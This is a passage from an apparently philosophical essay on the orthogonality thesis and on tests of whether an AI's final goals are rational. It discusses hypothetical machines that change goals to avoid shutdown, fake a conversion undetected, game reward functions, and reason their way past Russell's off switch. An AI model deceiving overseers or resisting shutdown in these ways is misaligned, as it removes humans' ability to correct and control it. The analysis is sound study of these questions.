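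- **Goals about goals.** It may want, for its own sake, to become an agent that compassion motivates.
- **Storage.** Part of its utility function may take up a lot of memory and almost never affect a decision, so that deleting it is worthwhile.

In an example from Häggström, a more powerful machine reads a paperclip maximiser's code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the other machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the other machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser rewrites its goal at once because that leads to more paperclips.

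Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) study such bargaining in more detail in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In their opening story, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and later makes its code easier to read so they can verify the change.

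Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the programmers will switch the machine off with probability q if it keeps its goal, and will certainly leave it running if it changes. Keeping the goal is then worth (1 − q) × 1,000,000 expected paperclips. If a compromise goal would yield 300,000, the machine should adopt it when q is above 0.7. But full conversion to human flourishing yields only 1,000, so it beats keeping the goal only when q is above 0.999. Such pressure favours the smallest concession that will satisfy the other side. The machine would do better still if it could fake a conversion undetected, which is why Miller and colleagues say that others must be able to observe its goals at least in part.

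They conclude that orthogonality depends on an agent's surroundings. If one machine is far more powerful than everyone else, it doesn't need to please anyone and can keep any goal. If a few others are strong enough to matter, it will probably change its goals somewhat. If many equally capable machines compete so fiercely that falling slightly behind means destruction, the survivors will give up nearly all of their original goals and end up with almost the same utility function. This contradicts a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. It is consistent with the weaker claim that almost any such combination is possible in some environment.

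In most of these cases the agent changes its goal because the change serves the old goal, not because it has discovered that the new one is better. Goals about goals are different. A machine that wanted, as an end in itself, to have whatever goals there is most reason to have could reject the goal of making paperclips on its merits, much as Lindenfors imagined. But somebody would have to give it that aim, or it would have to acquire it in training.

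### Whether moral knowledge would motivate it

There is a more ambitious argument that a superintelligence would be good whatever goal it began with:

1. There are objective moral truths. This is moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is moral internalism.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

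The premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true) accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% favoured the opposite view. The figures don't show how many accept both, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

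Many internalists hold only that people are motivated by their moral judgements if they are practically rational or psychologically normal, and a machine might be neither. Even on the stronger principle that moral judgements always provide some motivation, other motives could outweigh it, so a maximiser might be slightly reluctant to dismantle a city and still do it.

Dung's main reply grants the stronger principle. Strong internalists accept that there could be amoralists, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and has no inclination to follow it. But they say that the professor isn't really making moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. They can say the same of a superintelligence that condemns killing and then kills everyone. So we can use internalism to classify what the machine says, but not to predict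 how it will behave.

A realist might object that a machine that makes no real moral judgements hasn't grasped the moral truths, so it can't be superintelligent in every respect. We could define superintelligence that way, but we would then have to know what motivated a machine before we could call it superintelligent, and a machine that failed only this requirement would be just as good at engineering or strategy. Constitutivists faced the same problem when they built respect for others into the definition of an agent.

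Häggström calls the combination of realism, moral knowledge and motivation a "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he concedes that it would defeat most of his case for stable goals. Even if the combination held, the outcome might not be good for people. He cites Bostrom's example of a world in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert as much matter as possible into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains.

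### Whether goals change with understanding

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) rejects the assumption that an agent's goal is separate from its understanding of the world. One reason is that the agent interprets its goal using concepts it may later revise. Another is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. According to Totschnig, it would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, so it would drop any goal it couldn't trace to a value it recognised.

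This second argument can be disputed, though Totschnig considers it incontrovertible. A machine could know that people justify their goals by appeal to values and still see no need to justify its own. It could also say that it values paperclips and give no further reason. Korsgaard's premise that a rational agent must take its ends to be good has a similar problem.

Totschnig is more convincing about how people change. Defenders of goal stability often say that people reorient their lives only because evolution has left them with a muddle of competing drives rather than a truly final goal. Totschnig replies that people sometimes change direction because they have come to see the source of value differently. A monk who loses his faith, for example, leaves the monastery because prayer no longer seems worthwhile to him, without asking whether leaving will lead to more prayer. His goal has changed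 through learning, although he never chose to change it.

The numerical argument doesn't cover such cases, because it concerns only changes that an agent considers and chooses. A maximiser would have a reason to prevent its goal from drifting as it learned, but it would need to foresee the drift and know how to stop it. This might be difficult if its goal were spread across the same neural network as its knowledge. Totschnig infers that we needn't fear a machine that relentlessly makes paperclips, and that we can't hope to control a superhuman AI by giving it a good goal. The possibility of drift supports the second conclusion better than the first, because a goal can drift without improving.

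The philosopher Peter Railton suggests why greater intelligence might tend to improve a bad goal. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he proposes that there may be a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethically relevant features of a situation. If so, removing an agent's ethical sensitivity would also damage its general intelligence. Part of the case comes from child development. Infants can't predict the world around them without understanding the people in it. By nine months they can work out people's goals from their behaviour, and later they decide whom to learn from by watching how people deal with others. By three or four, children question rules they consider harmful or unfair, even when someone in authority made them.

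Railton also cites research that found psychopaths have trouble paying attention, controlling impulses and anticipating bad outcomes, even for themselves, contrary to their popular image as cold and brilliant. People with Machiavellian personalities are harder to explain, since they can be quite intelligent and very successful. Railton replies that they succeed by exploiting communities other people built, and that they couldn't sustain a good community themselves. Similarly, self-driving cars would learn faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its data to itself to gain an advantage.

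This evidence suggests that intelligence and ethical sensitivity develop together in people, but the link may not hold in machines. A paperclip maximiser would also pool data if that led to more paperclips, and it could cooperate with copies of itself without any ethical concern. Railton says that an artificial system could have something like empathy if it modelled other agents' internal states and gave weight to their goals for their own sake. Learning about people would help a system model them, but it is less clear how it would lead the system to give their goals that weight.

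Railton seems to recognise this in more recent work. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) write that general intelligence "cannot be divorced" from social intelligence and the capacity for ethical decisions. But they add that what AI agents learn from others depends heavily on the agents' reward functions. They think interaction can make an agent safer only if its reward function gives weight to harms and benefits to others. In that case the concern for others comes from the developers, and intelligence helps the agent act on it.

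### Arguments from evolution and selection

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. The argument starts from a limit on computation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸. No computer could check them all, and the real world is far more complicated. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost everything and concentrate on what is relevant. The difficulty of doing this is called the frame problem.

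In animals, values do much of this filtering. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can harm it, so the reaction is both a warning and a prediction. Heylighen thinks that language models have acquired something similar from human writing, which mixes knowledge with values. If someone asks a model to design a paperclip factory, it won't suggest using people as raw material, because that would be a very implausible way to continue the text. According to Heylighen, a machine that followed a single utility function and ignored all other values would lose these filters and be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities.

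The last step of this argument is the weakest. Chess programs have one goal and play very well without checking 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, because they have learned which positions are promising. AlphaZero learned this by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton report that it improved as its developers removed human input. The frame problem shows that a machine can't calculate everything from first principles. The machine therefore needs good filters, but they can all serve a single final goal, so the frame problem doesn't show that it must care about many things for their own sake.

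Heylighen's account fits today's chatbots better, though it depends on plausible text usually being decent. Further training can also change what a model is likely to write. Heylighen accepts that forcing a model to maximise one measure would encourage reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Heylighen considers this a reason not to build such a system, but it isn't evidence that the system would correct itself.

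*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. It disputes that training, self-modification and competition would be likely to produce one. A maximiser would have to keep translating the idea of a paperclip into its latest theory of physics, while competing with rivals that sought power and understanding directly. The essay predicts that selection will favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake.

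The essay takes especially seriously the objection that a machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once, because after eliminating its rivals it would no longer face selection. The essay replies that the machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. But a paperclip maximiser could value intelligence as a means to these ends. To show that selection would replace paperclips as its final goal, the argument requires competition to continue and the disadvantage of pursuing paperclips to be large enough to decide the outcome.

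It is also doubtful that selection generally favours intelligence. A reader commenting on the essay points out that ants are very successful, and that swarms of simple programs that copy themselves quickly and with few resources might outcompete very clever ones. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence and that the cleverest species have not been more likely to survive mass extinctions. Animal evolution may be a poor guide to machines that can redesign themselves, but it is evidence against assuming that intelligence naturally wins.

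Even if the selection argument is right, and the machine comes to want more and more intelligence instead of paperclips, this change would not necessarily correct its goal. Selection favours goals that help agents survive and spread, whether or not there is good reason to have those goals. Acquiring intelligence for its own sake may be no more worthwhile than acquiring paperclips.

### What is possible and what training makes likely

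*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people slide between three claims:

- Almost any goal could in principle go with high intelligence.
- There is a substantial chance that advanced AI will in fact have bad goals.
- An agent's intelligence tells us almost nothing about its goals.

According to the essay, Bostrom's arguments support only the possibility claim. When its author polled readers on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. These samples are tiny, but they suggest the name "orthogonality" misleads people.

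Intelligence and goals could easily be related in practice. Bostrom himself expects that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, however, points out that nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with human life. If such goals are about as easy to instil as any others, most highly intelligent machines will have them. But they will have them because developers chose them, not because the machines worked out which goals were worth having.

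The way developers train many AI systems gives some support to orthogonality. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward function that comes from outside it. Dung notes that developers can train systems to do very well on almost any reward function, including a pointless one. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earns points, although nobody meant the game to be played that way. Greater skill doesn't make such a program more likely to stop, and it may make the program better at finding loopholes.

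Dung treats this as evidence about superintelligence rather than proof. A game score can train a system to play one game, but perhaps only certain reward functions can produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If so, general ability would put some limits on a system's goals. The argument may also fail for systems trained by other methods, and it assumes that the reward function determines the goal. A system might instead learn to pursue something that only tended to accompany reward in training, as the language model in the maze seems to have done with keys.

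Human evolution is the best-known case of such a mismatch. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people use contraception and devote their lives to mathematics or animal welfare. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* cites this as evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. The example also shows how little an agent need care about the process that shaped it. People who use contraception may understand natural selection, but this gives them no reason to want more children. A machine might likewise understand its designers' intentions without caring about them.

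## How an artificial agent's goals could be assessed

If greater intelligence won't reliably correct a bad goal, people need some other way to judge what a machine aims at. Philosophers who disagree about whether final goals can be irrational have still proposed several ways to criticise them, and we can turn these into tests of an artificial agent:

- Does the goal assume something false about what exists?
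- Would the goal survive full and vivid knowledge of the facts?
- Does the agent want to have the goal?
- Can the agent specify its final goals, weigh them against each other and replace them for reasons?
- Would the goal change if the considerations in its favour disappeared?

To use any of these tests, we must already know the agent's goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer it from behaviour alone. An engineer who wrote the goal into a program by hand is therefore better placed to apply the tests than one who has to guess the goal of a trained network.

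### Goals about things that don't exist

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI programmed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Its plans were sensible and its preferences may be consistent, but there is nothing for it to maximise. Even Hume allowed criticism of a goal that, like this one, rests on a false supposition.

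An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. When the agent adopts a better model, its goal may have no clear meaning in the new terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a machine that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its basic description of the world may not mention them at all. People can have such crises too. A believer who loses faith, like Totschnig's monk, has to rebuild a whole set of preferences, as LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* points out.

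To run the test, we list what the goal presupposes and check the list against the best available model of the world. An aim doesn't fail just because its object doesn't exist yet, or nobody could rationally set out to build a bridge. It fails if it depends on something that the model rules out. When something is missing, we can still look for a part of the new model that does the same job, and de Blanc proposes a method for this. Let U be a utility function over the states of the old model, and let φ(r | s) be the probability that state s of the new model corresponds to state r of the old one. The translated utility function is

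$$U'(s)=\sum_{r}\varphi(r\mid s)\,U(r)$$

To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second function that translates in the other direction, and adjusts both until each model can be used in place of the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations, and neither comparison depends on what the states are called.

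De Blanc tried this on a robot whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to be at the right-hand end. The robot can step left or right and can detect only whether it is at one of the ends. Its model is then replaced with one that has five positions. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program matched the old ends with the new ends and treated the new middle position as about equally likely to be the old second or third. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been the second position from the left, the new second position would have scored 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

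De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. It is also flawed as a test because it always produces some translation. Applied to souls, it would pick out whatever in the new science behaved most like a soul, however slight the resemblance. Someone still has to decide how bad the match must be before the goal counts as having lost its object.

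There may be no correct answer about whether a goal is defective when it relies on a concept that science has revised. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) suspects that, for some of our concepts, only our own disposition to keep using them settles whether they still apply after our scientific picture changes. Chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, but they kept the word "acid" through several changes of mind about what acids are. The best reply is that some cases are clear. A machine built to collect phlogiston has a defective goal because phlogiston doesn't exist, whatever we say about a machine that collects acids.

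Unattractive goals also tend to do better on this test. A goal about bent pieces of steel wire is much safer from an ontological crisis than a goal about human flourishing. Tegmark points out that a machine might find "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" as undefined as saving souls. The only goals guaranteed to stay well defined are those stated in physical terms, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, and nobody has found one of these that is also desirable. Maximising entropy, for instance, would eventually leave the universe uniform and unchanging.

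Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's inputs, as Hutter did with AIXI's reward signal, because the inputs stay the same when the machine's model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want a machine to change the world, and a machine whose goal depends only on a signal may tamper with the signal instead.

### Goals that would survive the facts

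Many goals presuppose nothing false but still depend on ignorance. Someone may want to be a lawyer without ever having seen what lawyers do all day. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it would fade. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), the person receives all the relevant information that the science of the time can supply, in an "ideally vivid way". The information is detailed, and the person is alert, doesn't doubt it, and may go over it several times.

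Brandt's test places no limits on what people may want, so an instrumentalist can accept it. It should show the irrationality of an ambition based on a glamorized picture of a job, or of a fear of all dogs caused by one childhood bite.

Related theories use full information to define what is good for a person. This isn't quite the same as a rational goal, because someone can rationally give up their own good for other people, but the difficulties are similar. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers have revised the idea:

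1. Something is good for me if I want it. But I may want a drug because I don't know what it will do to me in the long run.
2. Something is good for me if I would want it with full information about it. But I might not understand the information, or know what the alternatives are like.
3. Something is good for me if I would want it after experiencing every life open to me, with enough intelligence to understand them all and no mistakes about means. But that person may be very unlike me. A labourer who had learned advanced mathematics might love difficult proofs, which tells us little about what would be good for the actual labourer.
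4. Something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my actual situation, would want me to want it.

The last version, Peter Railton's, handles simple cases well. For example, my informed self already knows when the film starts and so doesn't want to look it up, but would want me to.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that people can represent the same facts in different ways, which may all be vivid and yet affect desires differently. For example, a patient might want an operation after studying an accurate table of survival rates but not after watching an accurate film of the procedure. A tester could require a desire to persist under every accurate presentation of the facts, but few human desires would meet that requirement.

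Engineers can partly address this objection for a machine by saving a copy of the program, presenting the same facts in a hundred ways and seeing how often the goal changes. Such tests also help with a dispute over Brandt's account of irrational desires. Brandt wanted to count a desire as irrational only if repeated exposure to the facts would actually weaken it, not if we could merely conceive of its weakening. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* replies that what "would" happen is itself only imagined. With software, testers can often carry out the exposure and observe the result.

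In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel considers the approach unworkable. An essay on LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author explains his objections and asks whether they also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Sobel argues that some lives can be judged only from the inside, and that living one of them may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. For example, a nun and a gambler could hardly live each other's lives with an open mind. The informed adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that anyone could judge well after this, or even stay sane. Advisers from different times might also disagree, and an adviser used to perfect knowledge might decide that someone as limited as the actual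 person would be better off dead.

Crazy88 and a co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person that have developed differently, and letting them vote and trade like members of a parliament, so that nobody needs to forget anything. They admit that no member could compare all the lives, and that the last objection may still stand. But they point out that Sobel was criticising a definition, which has to give the right answer every time, whereas an AI needs only a reasonably accurate method of finding out what people value. The same defence works for a test of an agent's goals. If nearly every well-informed copy of an agent abandons a goal, that is good evidence against it, even if the copies disagree about what to pursue instead.

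The philosopher Don Loeb raises a dilemma that MIT OpenCourseWare also describes. If we give an agent only the information it can absorb, we may leave out facts that matter, but if we first make it cleverer, we learn what the cleverer agent wants rather than what the original would want. The dilemma is harder to avoid with machines because making a neural network cleverer usually means training it further, which can change its goals in ways unrelated to the facts.

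Shemmer adds that the informed adviser needs some standard for giving advice. If my informed self wanted leisure for himself and a life of hard work for me, we would think he wanted me to suffer, not that hard work was good for me. We can't solve this by requiring him to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

The paperclip maximiser passes Brandt's test because it already knows almost everything relevant, and no fact about paperclips or people reduces its interest in making paperclips. The test is somewhat useful for people because vivid information often changes what they want. If a machine's design prevents information from affecting its final goal, the goal's survival is evidence only about the design. A careful tester would therefore first check that information can change some of the machine's final goals.

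### Goals the agent wants to have

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but one hates this desire and wishes it didn't move him to act, while the other is happy with it. The unwilling addict has a second-order preference (a preference about which preferences to have) that conflicts with his desire for the drug. Robert Nozick called the absence of such conflicts rational integration, and Stanovich made it central to the broad theory of rationality. Checking for these conflicts allows us to criticise a goal without using a standard from outside the agent.

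To apply the test, we ask whether the agent would keep a goal if it could change it. A chatbot trained to flatter its users might remove this tendency if it could edit itself. The flattery would then be a habit it was stuck with. Stanovich thinks people also differ in how strongly they want to act on good reasons, and that this is separate from their ability to form second-order preferences. An agent might similarly be able to examine its goals but never want to.

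A conflict between an agent's attitudes doesn't show which one is wrong. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, imagine an addict called Sherlock who wants a drug but doesn't want to want it. If irrationality is only inconsistency, an AI assistant could make him consistent by helping him either give up the drug or stop minding that he wants it. Similarly, Carnegie is a philanthropist who gives away large sums because he thinks he should, but hates doing it. He could learn to enjoy giving or stop believing that he ought to give. Most of us think Sherlock should give up the drug because we know what addiction does to people, not because his wish not to want it is a preference about a preference.

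Frankfurt's followers say that second-order preferences have more authority because they express where the person stands. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order preference is only one more preference. If Sherlock's desire for the drug needs approval from a higher-order preference, so does his preference to be rid of that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can stop this regress by committing decisively to one desire, since no conflict is then left to settle. People do stop somewhere, but they can commit as decisively to a foolish goal as to a sensible one.

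The paperclip maximiser shows that the test may establish little. It would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them, so it prefers to go on wanting them. It also prefers to keep that preference, because losing it might lead to losing the goal, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. Its preferences are therefore more fully integrated than any person's. But every level of preference is based on the number of paperclips, so the agreement between levels gives the goal no independent support.

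We could reply that an agent really endorses a goal only if it wants to have that goal for its own sake, not because having it is useful. But engineers could add a term to the machine's utility function that rewards it for caring about paperclips. The machine would then value having this goal for its own sake and pass the stricter test, yet the goal would seem no more rational than before.

People can also be brought up to endorse their values, which raises the same problem. Parents and teachers often try to make children approve of the values they teach, and someone raised under severe oppression may sincerely endorse an obedient life. Frankfurt thought that it doesn't matter how people come to identify with their desires. Others think that an endorsement should count only if the agent could withdraw it on reflection. This view seems better, since it doesn't reject values just because they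 were instilled, but it depends on whether the agent can reason about its ends.

### Reasoning about ends

Aristotle wrote that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". A doctor, for example, doesn't ask whether to heal. Stuart Russell and others read this as support for instrumentalism, but Sparks and Wright disagree. They think Aristotle is interested in what would count as achieving the end. They compare a doctor with a geometer who wants to draw a square inside a circle. The geometer can't use just any method that produces the right shape, because each step has to be a proper geometrical construction. Likewise, an orator hasn't achieved good persuasion if the audience ends up with a false belief, or with a belief produced by a trick.

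Several later philosophers have argued more directly that people can reason about final goals, and their work suggests three abilities to look for.

Henry Richardson pointed out that many final ends are vague, and that one way we reason about them is by specifying them, or making them more definite. A woman who wants to be a good mother may conclude that this includes going to her daughter's concerts but not choosing her friends. Going to the concerts is then part of what she takes good motherhood to be, rather than a means to it.

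Another way to assess goals is to weigh them against each other. Aurel Kolnai argued that even choosing means usually involves this, because the means to one end can get in the way of others. When a man finds out how much a voyage would cost and how long it would keep him from his family, he has to think again about how much the voyage matters.

The last is adopting new goals and dropping old ones. David Schmidtz explained how this could be rational without a fixed goal that already determines which ones to choose. A student may want to find a career she can devote herself to. She satisfies this wish by coming to care about something else, such as medicine, for its own sake. Schmidtz called goals like hers maieutic, from the Greek for midwifery, because they give birth to other goals.

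A tester could give a machine a vague final goal, then two final goals that it can't fully satisfy together, and then a good argument against one of them. The machine should settle each case, give its reasons, and then act on what it decided. It should also reject bad arguments, because a system that gives up a goal whenever someone objects is suggestible rather than rational. Orderly behaviour alone wouldn't be enough to pass. Sparks and Wright describe Emma, who gives money to people in need when the mood takes her and rarely thinks about why. On their Aristotelian view, she would be acting without reflection even if her conduct exactly matched a virtuous person's.

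A paperclip maximiser with an exact goal fails this test. It has no vagueness to resolve and no second final goal to weigh against the first, and it would replace its goal only to get more paperclips. A machine whose single fixed goal was curing malaria would fail in the same way, so the criticism isn't specific to paperclips. A gangster who carefully balanced power against family life might pass, unless Aristotle is right that no one can deliberate well in the service of a bad end.

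One objection to testing whether reasons can change an agent's ends is that no machine could pass. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) argues that an artificial agent may have several competing incentives but can't freely choose which to act on, because it always acts on whichever best satisfies its performance measure. A programmer can make it do what is right, but can't make it choose to do so because it is right, which is what Kant required. This description fits a program that calculates a score before every move, but it fits a trained neural network less well, because the network needn't use its training measure when it acts. The test also doesn't require freedom in Kant's sense, since reasons could change the ends of a machine whose every step has a cause.

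Chai and Railton write that people currently set most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger tells a self-driving car where to go, and that the system is free only to form sub-goals and plans. But they see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this. Animals and people also revise their end goals, and an agent with fixed responses saves effort but adapts badly when circumstances change.

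It is also hard to tell whether a machine has really replaced a final goal, because Häggström's reply to Lindenfors showed that we can describe any change of goal as serving a deeper goal that stayed the same. Schmidtz's student seems to fit this description, since she takes up medicine to satisfy an earlier wish. But that wish is too general to explain why she chose medicine. Teaching would have satisfied it too, so she has to consider what is good about medicine and teaching themselves. If a machine's supposed deeper goal is equally general, it doesn't explain the choice either, and the machine must be reasoning about ends or picking one at random.

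### Goals that depend on their reasons

People often keep a goal after the reason for it is gone. A committee formed to save a local hospital may keep raising money for years after the hospital is safe. To test for this in an artificial agent, we can identify a reason for one of its goals, remove that reason and see whether the goal changes. As a control, we also change something irrelevant. Suppose an agent is raising money for flood victims. It should stop, or at least reconsider, if it learns that the government has compensated them in full. It should carry on if it learns only that the river has a different name. If it stops in 80% of runs in the first case and 75% in the second, it is probably responding to any surprising news.

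The test can also show that an agent's stated reasons aren't why it keeps its goal. An agent might say it is raising money because the victims are poor, then continue with the same effort after learning that they are rich.

This test seems to work only for goals that rest on some further consideration. A man who wants to avoid agony can't name one for us to remove. But a final goal can still depend on features of its object. If a drug kept the man's nerve signals the same but removed everything unpleasant about them, we would expect him to stop minding. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays responds to the wrong feature, because changing only the name of the day changes how much he cares.

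A more serious objection is that a goal can respond to bad reasons. Someone who works on malaria because of a horoscope may well stop if the horoscope changes. The paperclip maximiser responds precisely to one consideration, the number of paperclips. To rate either goal as less rational, the tester has to judge which considerations count in favour of a goal. An instrumentalist will refuse to make that judgement about final goals, while those who agree with Parfit will say that final goals cannot be assessed without it.

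Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that artificial agents should themselves respond to normative reasons for adopting ends. In their view, a system that takes efficient steps towards a pointless end "isn't really an intelligent machine", however well it satisfies human preferences. They treat having good ends as part of intelligence, whereas others would call such a machine intelligent but not rational.

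### Machines that are unsure what people want

Wright and Sparks developed their view in response to Stuart Russell. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. The risk is that people, like King Midas, will get exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Russell proposes that machines instead pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. The machines would learn about them from what people say and do, and their uncertainty would give them a reason to ask before acting.

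Russell illustrates this with a robot, Robbie, that is thinking of booking a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Let U be the value of the booking to her. Robbie can book at once, which is worth the average of U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait and let Harriet either approve the plan or switch it off. If she always knows what she wants, waiting is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\geq\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

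because she stops exactly those plans that she would dislike. Suppose Robbie thinks that U could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Robbie waits, there is a 60% chance that Harriet approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18. Robbie therefore has a reason to let her use the off switch. If it were already certain that she would like the hotel, it would gain nothing by waiting.

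Wright and Sparks regard Russell's machine as an important improvement because it has to consider what its ends should be, but it does this only by working out what people want. If people wanted something pointless, such as a continent full of paperclips, the machine would help them get it. Russell recognises that doing what people want isn't always good. He opposes machines loyal to a single owner, for example, because they might help that owner hurt others. Wright and Sparks answer that whole societies can want bad things, and that slavery would be wrong even if everyone in the world, including the slaves, approved of it.

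They add that uncertainty is ad hoc in Russell's design. A machine that tried to respond to reasons would naturally be unsure, because it is often hard to know what is worth doing.

But changing what the machine is uncertain about also changes its reason to accept the off switch. Suppose that Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e, either stopping a good plan or approving a bad one. Waiting is then worth 18 − 26e, which beats booking at once only if e is below about 0.31. Russell's machine is uncertain about what Harriet would like, and few people are wrong about that a third of the time. A machine uncertain about what was truly worth doing might estimate that Harriet is wrong about that much more often, which would give it a reason to go ahead without asking her.

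### The case for leaving ends to people

There are good reasons not to let machines choose ends. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that even if engineers could build artificial moral agents, the machines might not share our values. It also calls the project unrealistic, partly because philosophers still disagree about whether current systems are agents. And machines that did judge ends correctly might treat people as children. Sparks and Wright imagine a man called Ebenezer, whose preferences are perfectly consistent and who neglects his friends and everything else to make money. An Aristotelian assistant would conclude that he needs wealth in the right amount, as part of a good life, and would refuse to help him get more. Many people would say that Ebenezer has a right to make his own mistakes. Rawls argued that reasonable people will always disagree about the good life and shouldn't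 impose their own conception of it on others.

Sparks and Wright reply partly that a machine would have to learn about the human good from human beings. Compassion and courage help people see what a situation calls for, and in their view only humans can have human virtues. This gives the machine a reason to listen to people but doesn't oblige it to obey them. Sparks and Wright also consider a more limited rule, which they associate with John Stuart Mill. The machine would accept people's decisions about their own lives unless those decisions would harm others. This rule would protect Ebenezer's freedom while giving the machine some grounds for rejecting an end.

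Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also thinks people should mainly aim to build AIs that follow instructions. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. When a well-behaved AI is unsure about a harder question, it can often just ask.

An AI can't always ask people how it should act, and Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A very capable AI will be able to predict how people will react to what it tells them far better than any teacher or advertiser can. It will constantly have to decide which ways of influencing people are acceptable, and our ideas about this are underdeveloped. Some cases may be too complicated to explain to a human, and others may leave no time to ask. Asking can also raise the same problem, because if the AI knows that people will answer yes to one fair wording and no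 to another, it determines their answer when it chooses the wording.

People also can't settle these questions in advance, because they don't know which situations will arise. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a single correct way to extend our values to new cases. For instance, we may care how an AI decides whether experiments on pigs are acceptable without thinking that logic or evidence alone could settle the question. In such cases, an AI would have to reason as we would on reflection. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be able to do this eventually, and worries more about whether they will be inclined to. A reader objects that people disagree so much about philosophy that many human ways of doing it must be wrong, and that copying any one of them would impose it on everyone else.

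Leaving ends to people means a machine has less to judge, but it still needs judgement. An assistant that takes every final goal from its users still has to work out what "don't manipulate anyone" requires in cases that none of them imagined. Richardson called this specifying an end, and we can test how well a machine does it without giving it authority to replace the end.

### Three systems compared

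The table applies the tests to a conventional chess engine, a paperclip maximiser with an exactly defined goal, and a present-day language-model assistant. The assistant is the hardest to assess because its users give it goals that change from one conversation to the next, and it may also have lasting goals from its training, which nobody has fully identified.

| Test | Chess engine | Paperclip maximiser | Language-model assistant |
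|---|---|---|---|
| True presuppositions | Passes, because the rules of chess define winning | Passes, because paperclips exist or can exist | Depends on the request. Not yet known for any lasting goals |
| Full information | Doesn't apply, because the engine can take in only facts about chess | Passes, but only because no information can change its goal | Not yet known, since a new wording may change its answers as much as a new fact |
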